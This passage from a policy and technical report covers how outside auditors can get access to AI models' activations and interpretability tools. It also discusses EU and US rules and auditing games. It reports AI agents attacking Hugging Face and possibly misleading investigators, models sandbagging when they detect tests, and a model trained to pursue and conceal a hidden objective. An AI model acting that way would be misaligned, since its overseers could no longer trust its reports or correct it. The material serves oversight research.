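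They also had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents built from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A probe makes mistakes too, but its readings don't depend on a language model's honesty.

METR has called for much broader inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted editorial independence and the kind of access given to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR was more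 positive, describing OpenAI as very forthcoming and the exercise as a strong precedent. OpenAI provided more than it had first agreed to, but it also chose the limits.

### Levels of access, and where activations fall

Charnock and colleagues describe access along three dimensions: what the evaluator can do with the model, what information the developer shares, and how long the evaluation lasts. They combine these into three levels of access. The last column of the table shows how these levels apply to the tools in this report.

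| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Dictionaries and probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a version trained without refusals, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Neither |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the auditor's data, sampling settings, token probabilities, filter scores | Adds tool configurations and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Neither |
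| AL3 | Adds all activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Both |

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers today. Their general definition of grey-box access includes seeing some activations, but their list for AL2 leaves activations out, so a developer could meet AL2 without letting an auditor run any probes. Their lists also don't include the developer's own dictionaries, although AL3's access to safety classifiers might cover a probe that the developer uses as a monitor.

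Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, because token probabilities give precise estimates from fewer samples. They also say that evaluators typically need more time to use deeper access, which matters much more for dictionaries. An auditor who receives activations on Monday and has to report on Friday will spend most of the week learning how the tools behave on an unfamiliar model.

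AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, ties access to the question being evaluated instead of defining levels. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of minimum operating conditions, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends giving evaluators system prompts, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, and fine-tuning access if customers can fine-tune the model. This approach is sensible, but auditors and developers can disagree about what access is sufficient. An auditor assessing whether a model conceals its intentions could say that this requires access to activations, and the developer could reply that behavioural tests are enough.

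*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates how much each type of access adds to risks such as model theft, accidental exposure and stolen credentials, then matches those risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote the framework for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with Google's support, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. To develop it further, they propose common terms for access, common security practices, and regular revision based on evidence from real evaluations.

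Hurel and colleagues rate reading a model's internals as high risk for both theft and accidental exposure. But their category combines activations with weights, and the theft they describe is someone copying the weights, so the rating is a poor guide to the risk from an auditor who receives probe scores through an interface. Their category for changing internals also combines steering, whose effect ends with the run, with retraining, which alters the model for everyone who uses it afterwards. A developer who applied these ratings unchanged would overestimate the danger of most interpretability work.

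Papers define the labels AL1 to AL3 differently, and at least one places selected activations and limited architecture information in AL2. A contract for "AL2 access" could therefore include or exclude activations, depending on which paper's definitions it follows. An auditor should instead list the layers, the permitted operations and the amount of data that may leave the developer's systems.

### A research interface

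The simplest way to share a model's internals is to send the auditor the weights, but few developers will do so. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A research interface avoids this by running the auditor's code where the model is hosted, so the auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights.

NNsight, an open-source Python library, shows how this works. It can send code to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded US service that runs large open-weight models for researchers. An analysis proceeds like this:

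1. The user's computer loads an outline of the model, with the names and sizes of its parts but no weights.
2. The user writes ordinary Python code that selects a part, such as the output of layer 20, and specifies what to do with the activation there.
3. NNsight sends the prompt and the code to NDIF.
4. NDIF runs the model and executes the user's code at the chosen point. The code can read the activation or replace it before the model continues.
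5. NDIF returns only the values that the user marked for saving.

To run a probe, an auditor would send the probe's weights and get one score per token. To run a dictionary, they would send the encoder, or select one already on the server, and get the active features. Steering only requires replacing the activation in step 4.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) cites NNsight and NDIF as evidence that the technology for deeper audits exists. It would need changes for a closed model, because NDIF isn't designed to keep models secret, and anyone can download most of the models it runs. A developer would have to hide the model's outline, which reveals the architecture, and stop users from saving the weights. Generic names for attachment points, like those in interp-engine, would help hide the architecture.

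The developer would also want to limit how much data leaves its machines. A limit low enough to prevent theft of the weights would also prevent an auditor from taking away enough activations to train a dictionary, so the training would have to happen on the developer's machines. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base as a stand-in for a closed model, and at two bytes per number, the weights take up about 61 gigabytes, while the activations for training a one-layer dictionary like Alibaba's take up about 2 terabytes.

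Probes need far less data. To test lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used at most 3,000 transcripts per model and averaged each layer's activations over each transcript. For Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers, that comes to about 49 megabytes per layer. A developer could release that much with little risk to the weights.

Activations can still reveal some secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have used token probabilities to work out the width of a closed model (the length of its activations). Anyone given a raw activation could find the width by counting its entries. Pairs of MLP inputs and outputs are more sensitive because someone could use them to train a working imitation of that part of the model, which is roughly what a transcoder is. A developer might reasonably return dictionary features and probe scores freely, limit how many raw residual-stream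 activations it returns, and withhold MLP pairs.

The auditor also needs to protect its tests, because the developer can see every prompt and probe that passes through its interface. Casper and colleagues' concern about developers who know the tests therefore applies here too. The developer could address this by keeping the logs from the staff who train the model. An auditor also can't easily tell whether the server is running the model that customers use. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the model file. The auditor would still need evidence that the hash belongs to the deployed model.

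The developer bears the main cost because it has to build the interface, provide computing power and review what auditors do. But once the interface exists, many auditors can use it for months, so this is probably the cheapest route per audit.

### A secure enclave

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the auditor loads an encrypted analysis, such as a probe and a set of test prompts. The hardware issues a signed record of the software inside, which both sides can use to check that software before they release their decryption keys. The enclave then runs the analysis and releases only the kinds of results both sides approved in advance.

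Unlike an ordinary interface, an enclave protects both parties by keeping the weights from the auditor and the auditor's prompts and probe from the developer. This would suit a regulator that wants to run the same confidential test on several companies' models.

Enclaves are poorly suited to exploratory work because each new analysis might need fresh approval. An auditor with a feature dictionary usually looks at the active features, forms a guess, writes new prompts and tries again. Charnock and colleagues also point out that current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

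An enclave's approved results can still reveal sensitive information. If they include raw activations, the auditor learns as much as through any other route. Tlaie and Farrell discuss differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can recover individual details. That would work for a statistic such as the share of conversations in which a feature is active, but it would obscure the individual readings that often give an auditor the first clue. Very capable attackers might also learn something from the hardware's timing or power use.

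In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect a model during remote evaluation, but said it was unknown whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. Nvidia now sells graphics processors with a version of this protection, so model size is probably less of an obstacle than setting up and checking the system. The purely mathematical alternatives are further from use. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is far from ready for modern language models. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that a given probe produced a given score without revealing the model, but it isn't clear whether they can work for models this large.

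### A supervised room

Auditors can also work at the developer's offices, on its computers, with no outside connection, and staff check what they take away. Other industries use escorts, document-review rooms and personnel screening in the same way. Because the weights never leave, the developer can allow almost any analysis, including steering and attribution graphs. On-site access is much better than an enclave for work with a dictionary because auditors can explore freely.

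Information leaks mostly through what people remember. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. The auditor also gives up privacy, since the developer's staff can watch the work. Each visit takes a lot of work to arrange, because the developer has to assign people to supervise and the auditors have to bring their software through a security review before they can start.

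Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation for security reasons but call it currently unfeasible as a general requirement. Governments might treat foreign inspectors as spies, and AI has no equivalent of the international agency that inspects nuclear sites. They think voluntary visits are possible, and the Hugging Face inquiry is an example. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices but still had no access to the main model, which shows that being on site doesn't guarantee access.

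### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements. At one end, a few embedded evaluators have a lot of access, and at the other, many independent auditors have much less.

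Embedding an evaluator in the company is the best route for the interpretability work itself. The evaluator has time to learn the company's tools, can ask the people who built them about known faults, and can train a dictionary on the company's computers. An evaluator who stays for months can also examine several versions of a model during training, before a release date is set.

The developer relies mainly on contracts and ordinary staff security to protect its secrets. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry of credentials and a formal process when people leave, since forgotten accounts can give attackers a way in. The bigger problem is that the evaluator is less independent, because they see colleagues every day, may hope for another contract and usually can't publish without permission. Companies could reduce these pressures by having someone else choose and pay the evaluators,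 and by letting outside auditors repeat a sample of their work through an interface.

An interface that returns probe scores and dictionary features seems the best first step for a company that wants to start now. It supports most uses of existing tools and exposes little. Auditors can then work in a supervised room on the few questions that need more access.

### The developer's tools or the auditor's own

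Activations are of limited use without a tool to interpret them, such as a dictionary of the model's features. Nobody has published a dictionary for a commercially available closed model, so an auditor has to borrow the developer's or train a new one.

Borrowing the developer's interpretability tools is much faster than building new ones. The developer may have spent months on its dictionaries and labels, and its staff know where they fail. The auditor can start searching on the first day, which could determine whether a one-week audit produces any results.

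The disadvantage is that the developer then influences what the auditor can find. The developer chose the training text and may have removed some features, as Goodfire did. It may also have trained the model against a feature, as the Qwen team did, which makes a low reading for that feature less reassuring. This influence doesn't require bad faith, since a company's tools may not reveal a problem its researchers never thought to look for.

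A rough calculation shows what a new dictionary would cost. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training a network takes about six, so

C ≈ T · (2N + 6P)

where C is the total number of operations, T is the number of tokens, N is the number of the model's parameters that each token passes through, and P is the number of parameters in the dictionary. Suppose a closed model uses 100 billion parameters per token and has activations of 10,000 numbers. A dictionary with 131,072 features then has about 2.6 billion parameters. With Alibaba's half a billion tokens, C is about 10²⁰. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about three days, and eight such chips would need about nine hours.

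Training on the 40 billion tokens that OpenAI used for its GPT-4 dictionary would take the same eight chips about a month, which is longer than 20 business days. An auditor could therefore train a modest dictionary for one layer during a normal evaluation, but probably not one as good as the developer's. The estimate leaves out failed attempts, labelling and checking, which may well take longer than the training.

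An independent auditor who uses a weaker dictionary may find nothing only because of the dictionary's limits. The developer could then cite that result as reassurance.

An auditor can train a useful probe on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Goyal and colleagues trained their lie detectors on between 100 and 3,000 transcripts. The auditor can write the examples, keep them private until the audit begins and fit the probe in minutes. It makes sense to search with the developer's dictionary and check the important findings with the auditor's own probes. If an independent probe detects signs of deception in a set of answers where the dictionary shows none, the auditor can spend the remaining time on those answers.

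Auditors can also test a borrowed dictionary before relying on it:

- run it on texts that clearly contain the behaviour in question, and see whether any feature responds
- measure the reconstruction error on the auditor's own test conversations
- hide the labels of 200 random features, write new ones from the passages that activate them, and compare
- ask for a written list of removed features and of any features that the developer used in training the model

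The relabelling test shows that the dictionary and its labels don't have to come from the same source. An auditor can use the developer's dictionary, write new labels for the few dozen features that matter, and get much of the benefit of independence in a few hours.

Training a new dictionary is worth the cost when the audit is meant to establish whether the developer has hidden something, or when the developer has trained the model against its own features. Hurel and colleagues recommend a strict ban on logging data in ways that would help someone imitate the model. An auditor who records millions of activations to train a dictionary could easily appear to breach such a ban, so the contract should explicitly permit this recording and say who keeps the dictionary afterwards.

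With NLAs there is hardly a choice, because an auditor can't train one without the weights or the developer's help.

### What auditors may publish

Developers usually make access conditional on confidentiality. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators negotiated wording to describe each removal. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers learn whether the investigators believe something important is missing, although readers can't verify that belief.

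The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also corrected errors in the draft and changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and its investigators knew that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this pressure influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor who needs a developer's permission to see activations would be under the same pressure, perhaps more, because only the developer can provide them.

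Interpretability findings are especially vulnerable to redaction. If OpenAI considers raw reasoning text too sensitive to publish in large amounts, a developer might well object to disclosing feature labels, activation values or the number of layers in its model. An auditor can prepare by agreeing with the developer, before work begins, on what the report may contain. For example, the report could give a probe's layer as a fraction of the model's depth, which shows roughly where the probe was attached without revealing the architecture. The agreement should also set a deadline for the developer's review and let the auditor publish the probe's error rate, any negative results and a description of what the developer removed.

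Some secrecy is justified. An auditor who discovers how to disable a model's safeguards shouldn't publish the method before the developer can respond. Hurel and colleagues recommend joint procedures for disclosing such findings and promises not to take legal action over good-faith research. Tlaie and Farrell support non-disclosure agreements with clear penalties and time limits, but say the agreements shouldn't weaken protection for whistleblowers.

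An access agreement should also name the developer's staff who may speak to the auditors and the subjects they may discuss. During the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to understand how the company had assembled the data it gave them. An auditor using a company's dictionary would need similar help to learn which features are unreliable.

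## What laws and public commitments let auditors demand

No law or public commitment in the European Union or the United States appears to give outside auditors their own right to read a model's activations, so what they can demand depends largely on who appoints or hires them. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act lets the European Commission inspect general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) and appoint outside experts to help. In the United States, state laws mainly require developers to publish documents, and under a voluntary national accord each company hires its own auditors.

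### The EU's power to inspect a model

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and normally starts by asking for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers face fines if they don't respond or if their answers are incomplete or misleading. The AI Office could use such a request to find out which interpretability tools a company has and what its staff found with them.

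Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office examine the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can do this to check a developer's compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An audit firm can't start an evaluation itself, but it can answer a public call and join a standing list of experts.

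Article 92 mentions access through APIs and other technical means, "including source code", which left some doubt about whether it covers activations. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) remove most of that doubt. The Commission may ask for the weights, access to the machines that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Activations are part of that state, so the rules almost certainly cover running a dictionary or probe and steering the model.

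Under the rules, the Commission may require a developer to turn off logging so that the developer can't study the experts' prompts and probes. The Commission can also set a minimum processing speed. Without one, a developer could grant access to activations but supply them too slowly for anyone to train a dictionary on them.

It is less clear whether the Commission could demand the developer's own interpretability tools. The rules require access to all the elements of the model that the evaluation needs, and a feature dictionary is not one of them, since the model runs the same without it. But the access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". If the developer's researchers can search a feature dictionary on an internal system, an expert with the same permissions could search it too. On this reading, the Commission can use the tools on the developer's systems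 but can't necessarily take a copy. A developer that has no interpretability tools doesn't have to build any.

When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence, but the people who know a company's tools best often learned about them under such a contract. The experts must also keep what they learn confidential, so an evaluation under Article 92 may produce little that other auditors can read.

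A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before its proceedings end if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

### How far the EU has used its powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*,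 dates the requests to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients.

The Commission's public statements became tougher after the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

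The Commission then asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, how they had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The last question matters for interpretability because activations become more valuable as evidence when a model's written reasoning becomes less reliable.

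If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office would have grounds for an evaluation under Article 92. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and market removal. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. As of late November, publicly known enforcement apparently still went no further than asking questions.

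The EU's power over unreleased models is uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The doubt presumably arises because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption could exclude the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

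### What the Code of Practice offers

The Act requires developers to evaluate their systemic-risk models, and a Code of Practice gives the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code or by other adequate means.

The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires companies to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". Gradients measure how the model's output would change if its internal numbers changed slightly, and logits are its raw scores for each possible next token. Outside evaluators must get adequate access on the same terms as the company's own teams.

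Much therefore depends on the word "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues criticise the Code for not specifying what this means in practice, and match their three access levels to the definition's three standards.

An auditor who wants activations has to argue that they are necessary to assess the risk in question. The argument is fairly strong for deception. Developers who follow the Code must minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, which includes detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. Anthropic's findings on test awareness suggest that a model's internals can contain evidence of this that its answers don't. The argument is weaker for testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon, where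 prompts and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests may be enough.

Developers can limit this access in several ways. They must weigh the security risks of deeper access, so they could cite those risks to justify withholding activations. They also don't need outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and can't find qualified evaluators. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days.

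For research after release, the Code gives outsiders stronger publication rights but less access to the model's internals. Developers must give selected evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This list doesn't include activations, though evaluators could compute them if the developer published the weights. If evaluators follow certain rules, the developer promises not to retaliate legally or technically, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. A promise covering both access to activations and publication would be much more useful to an interpretability auditor.

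The Code doesn't mention dictionaries, probes or other interpretability tools. An evaluator has no direct remedy if a developer refuses its request. But the developer has to describe the access it gave in its report to the AI Office, so the Office, which has power under Article 92, should at least be able to see a refusal.

### The open-source exemption

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. It still has to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

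A model released under a restrictive licence can lose the open-source exemption. *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, by the British law firm Slaughter and May, lists terms that disqualify a licence under the Commission's guidelines, such as restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes, or requiring another licence once a product has more than a certain number of users. A licence may still require anyone who distributes the model to use the same or compatible copyright terms.

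Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 and the Qwen License Agreement both appear to fail this test because they limit the number of monthly users. The Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 should qualify if they don't pose systemic risk. Google's terms for Gemma are harder to classify because they have no user limit but prohibit a long list of uses and let Google end the agreement after a breach.

Only the model's licence matters for this purpose, so Alibaba's restrictions on *Qwen-Scope* shouldn't affect the status of the Qwen3 models. A dictionary isn't a general-purpose model, because it can't perform tasks by itself, so someone who publishes only a dictionary has none of these duties.

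Even with the exemption, auditors can compute an open model's activations, and the AI Office can check whether the developer complies with the remaining duties. But auditors may lose information about how the developer trained the model, which could help them interpret an odd feature or trace a behaviour to its cause.

### State laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside evaluators. It doesn't require them to hire any, and it gives no one the right to inspect a model's internals or tools. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a developer can turn an auditor away without violating the law.

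The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger it, because the law focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk from behaviour outside an evaluation. Auditors who rely on these reports to decide what to investigate could miss some of the most informative cases.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess developers and publish annual reports. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office will have an ongoing interest in audit findings, but the act gives outside auditors no right to access a model's activations.

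The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, should produce more audits than either state law. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

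Companies could therefore sign contracts with auditors before anyone has set those standards. Unless the standards cover access, each contract will determine whether the auditor can read activations or use the company's tools. The Accord is voluntary, so an auditor who is refused access can't sue over it. The best time to ask for activations is before signing, while the company still has a deadline to meet.

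| Instrument | Who may inspect | Internals | Developer's interpretability tools | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office and experts the Commission appoints | Covered, including weights | Probably usable on the developer's systems; no clear duty to supply copies | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators the developer selects | Activations and gradients "as appropriate" | Not mentioned | No direct remedy; the AI Office may act under the Act |
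| California's SB 53 | No right for outsiders | Not covered | Not covered | Refusing an auditor is not a violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State office assesses developers; no right for auditors | No right for auditors | No right for auditors | Penalties concern the developer's duties to the state |
| White House Accord | Auditors the company hires | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | No legal penalty under the Accord |

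### Proposals for a federal law

On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If the board had a right to see activations and treated a refusal as one violation, a developer that refused for a year could be fined up to about $91 million. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million. Developers would take either fine seriously, but the board's usefulness to interpretability auditors would depend on whether its rules covered model internals.

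Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

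If evaluators didn't need a licence, small interpretability groups could do the work, but developers could also hire people who don't know how to use a feature dictionary. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation with specialist endorsements, and a non-profit body that audits the auditors. An endorsement in interpretability would be a reasonable compromise, since a regulator could recognise those skills without requiring them for every kind of test.

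In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, cited a comment that recommended copying the New York Federal Reserve, which has a team in every major bank in New York. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to use a company's interpretability tools if the law gave them the same permissions as staff.

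Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. This is a reasonable concern about any duty that only the richest developers could afford to meet. It seems weaker for a duty to let auditors read activations, because the leading developers have the most secrets to protect and would bear most of the burden.

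### Whether developers should have to deposit their tools

None of the laws, codes and commitments in the table appears to require a developer to publish an interpretability artifact or deposit a copy with a regulator. The closest provision is the Code of Practice's requirement that evaluations be reproducible. If an evaluation relied on a dictionary, nobody could reproduce it without that dictionary. But the Code lists releasing evaluation code and data securely to the AI Office as only one example of how a developer can show reproducibility, alongside others such as peer review. The Code also requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years, which would cover a description of a probe but not the probe itself.

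Under a deposit duty, a developer would give each tool to a regulator or trusted institute, which could let approved auditors use it. This would require much less of developers than publishing the tools. The best argument for it is that developers already cite interpretability results that outsiders can't repeat, such as Anthropic's NLA findings about Claude. The open letter's complaint about self-declared compliance applies especially to such results.

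A deposit would also save time. Auditors rarely have long enough to train a dictionary as good as the developer's, and a unit with 36 staff can't build new tools for every major model. After a developer retires a model, a deposited tool could still help investigators if someone had also kept the matching weights. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue for stable access to older models, so that others can replicate earlier evaluations.

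The trade-secret objection is weak for a simple probe but strong for an NLA or a full set of transcoders. Dictionaries fall in between, since their features may reveal subjects in the training data. Confidentiality rules would reduce the risk, but under EU procedures a company defending itself against the Commission can have its outside lawyers and technical experts examine documents in the case file, including some that other companies supplied. A developer could reasonably ask for assurance that its NLA would never enter such a file.

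Depositing tools creates security problems too. A store that held artifacts for every leading model would be an obvious target for thieves, and the theft of deception probes would probably do the most damage. NTIA recommended vetting researchers, limiting what they can access and monitoring their work, and it noted that an API can reduce the risk by giving researchers only indirect access to the model. These are good reasons to keep the tools on the developer's machines and let auditors run them there.

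The most serious objection may be that the tools are immature. Researchers have no agreed measure of dictionary quality, and many feature labels are wrong. A law written around dictionaries in 2024 would have missed NLAs and the Jacobian lens, and could have made companies maintain tools their own researchers had stopped using. Regulators might also read too much into a feature labeled "deception". Even Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to have deep access to internals, think the top two of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Goyal and colleagues find that additional access brings diminishing returns in some audit tasks, which is another reason not to demand every tool for every audit.

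A broad duty could also discourage the research it depends on. If every new artifact brought legal work and a risk of leaks, a company might build fewer of them or keep them too informal for the duty to cover. A narrower duty would apply only when a developer relies on an interpretability result in a safety report. The developer would have to keep the tool and the exact model version for a fixed period, and run the tool on an auditor's prompts when a regulator asked. No copy would leave the company, and the rule wouldn't need to name any particular method.

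This version also has an incentive problem, because developers could avoid the duty by leaving interpretability results out of their reports. Regulators could counter this by giving more weight to claims that outsiders can check. A duty to keep tools and run them on request seems justified now, at least for the most capable models. The case for compulsory deposit is weaker, but it would become stronger if developers refused reasonable requests to run their tools or if auditors found the results unreliable.

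## Choosing tools by what auditing experiments show

Access to activations and developers' tools is worth demanding only if it helps auditors find problems. Researchers usually test this with an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and another group looks for it. The first group knows what the fault is, so it can count how often the second group finds it with each tool. The results support deeper access much more for some questions than for others, and they depend heavily on how the researchers set up the game.

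### The model with a hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to do whatever it had learned would score well with a reward model, a program that rates a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe two stages of training. The model first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. Some were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason. To win, an auditor has to find the motive that connects the model's odd habits, not just notice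 individual habits such as adding chocolate to recipes.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams found the answer in a blind auditing game. Goyal and colleagues cite this result in their discussion of access because the three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only API access.

This result is weaker evidence for interpretability tools than it first appears. Only one team was limited to the API, and it might have failed even with more access. The winning teams had both the weights and the training data, so it's unclear which made the difference.

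### What the dictionary added to the training data

A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced human auditors with AI agents that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. A single agent found the model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on others.

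Bricken and colleagues considered both the interpretability tools and the data search key to winning, but the two overlapped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with a dictionary trained on the same text as the target model, including the documents about the invented study, but failed with one trained without those documents. The first dictionary may therefore have been an indirect way of searching the training data.

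Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with a dictionary trained only on generic text, and it didn't reliably help in any of their set-ups. The dictionary had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented reward-model bias. In this game, then, dictionaries seem to have added little beyond what the training data offered.

Goodfire's public Llama dictionaries, which were trained on public chat logs, are much more like the dictionary that failed than the one that worked. An auditor who can choose between using a generic dictionary and searching the training data should search the training data.

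### Natural language autoencoders without the training data

Auditors often can't get the training data, and some faults don't come from any particular document, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA could reveal the objective directly. Their auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that, without training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the answer and found descriptions that linked the habit to known reward-model biases.

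The NLA's training text didn't include the Oxford documents either. But like any NLA, it started as a copy of the target model, so its weights already held what the target had learned from those documents. An auditor who wants to repeat this success therefore needs an NLA made from the exact model under audit, and training one takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours.

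Several details of the experiment make the result less general:

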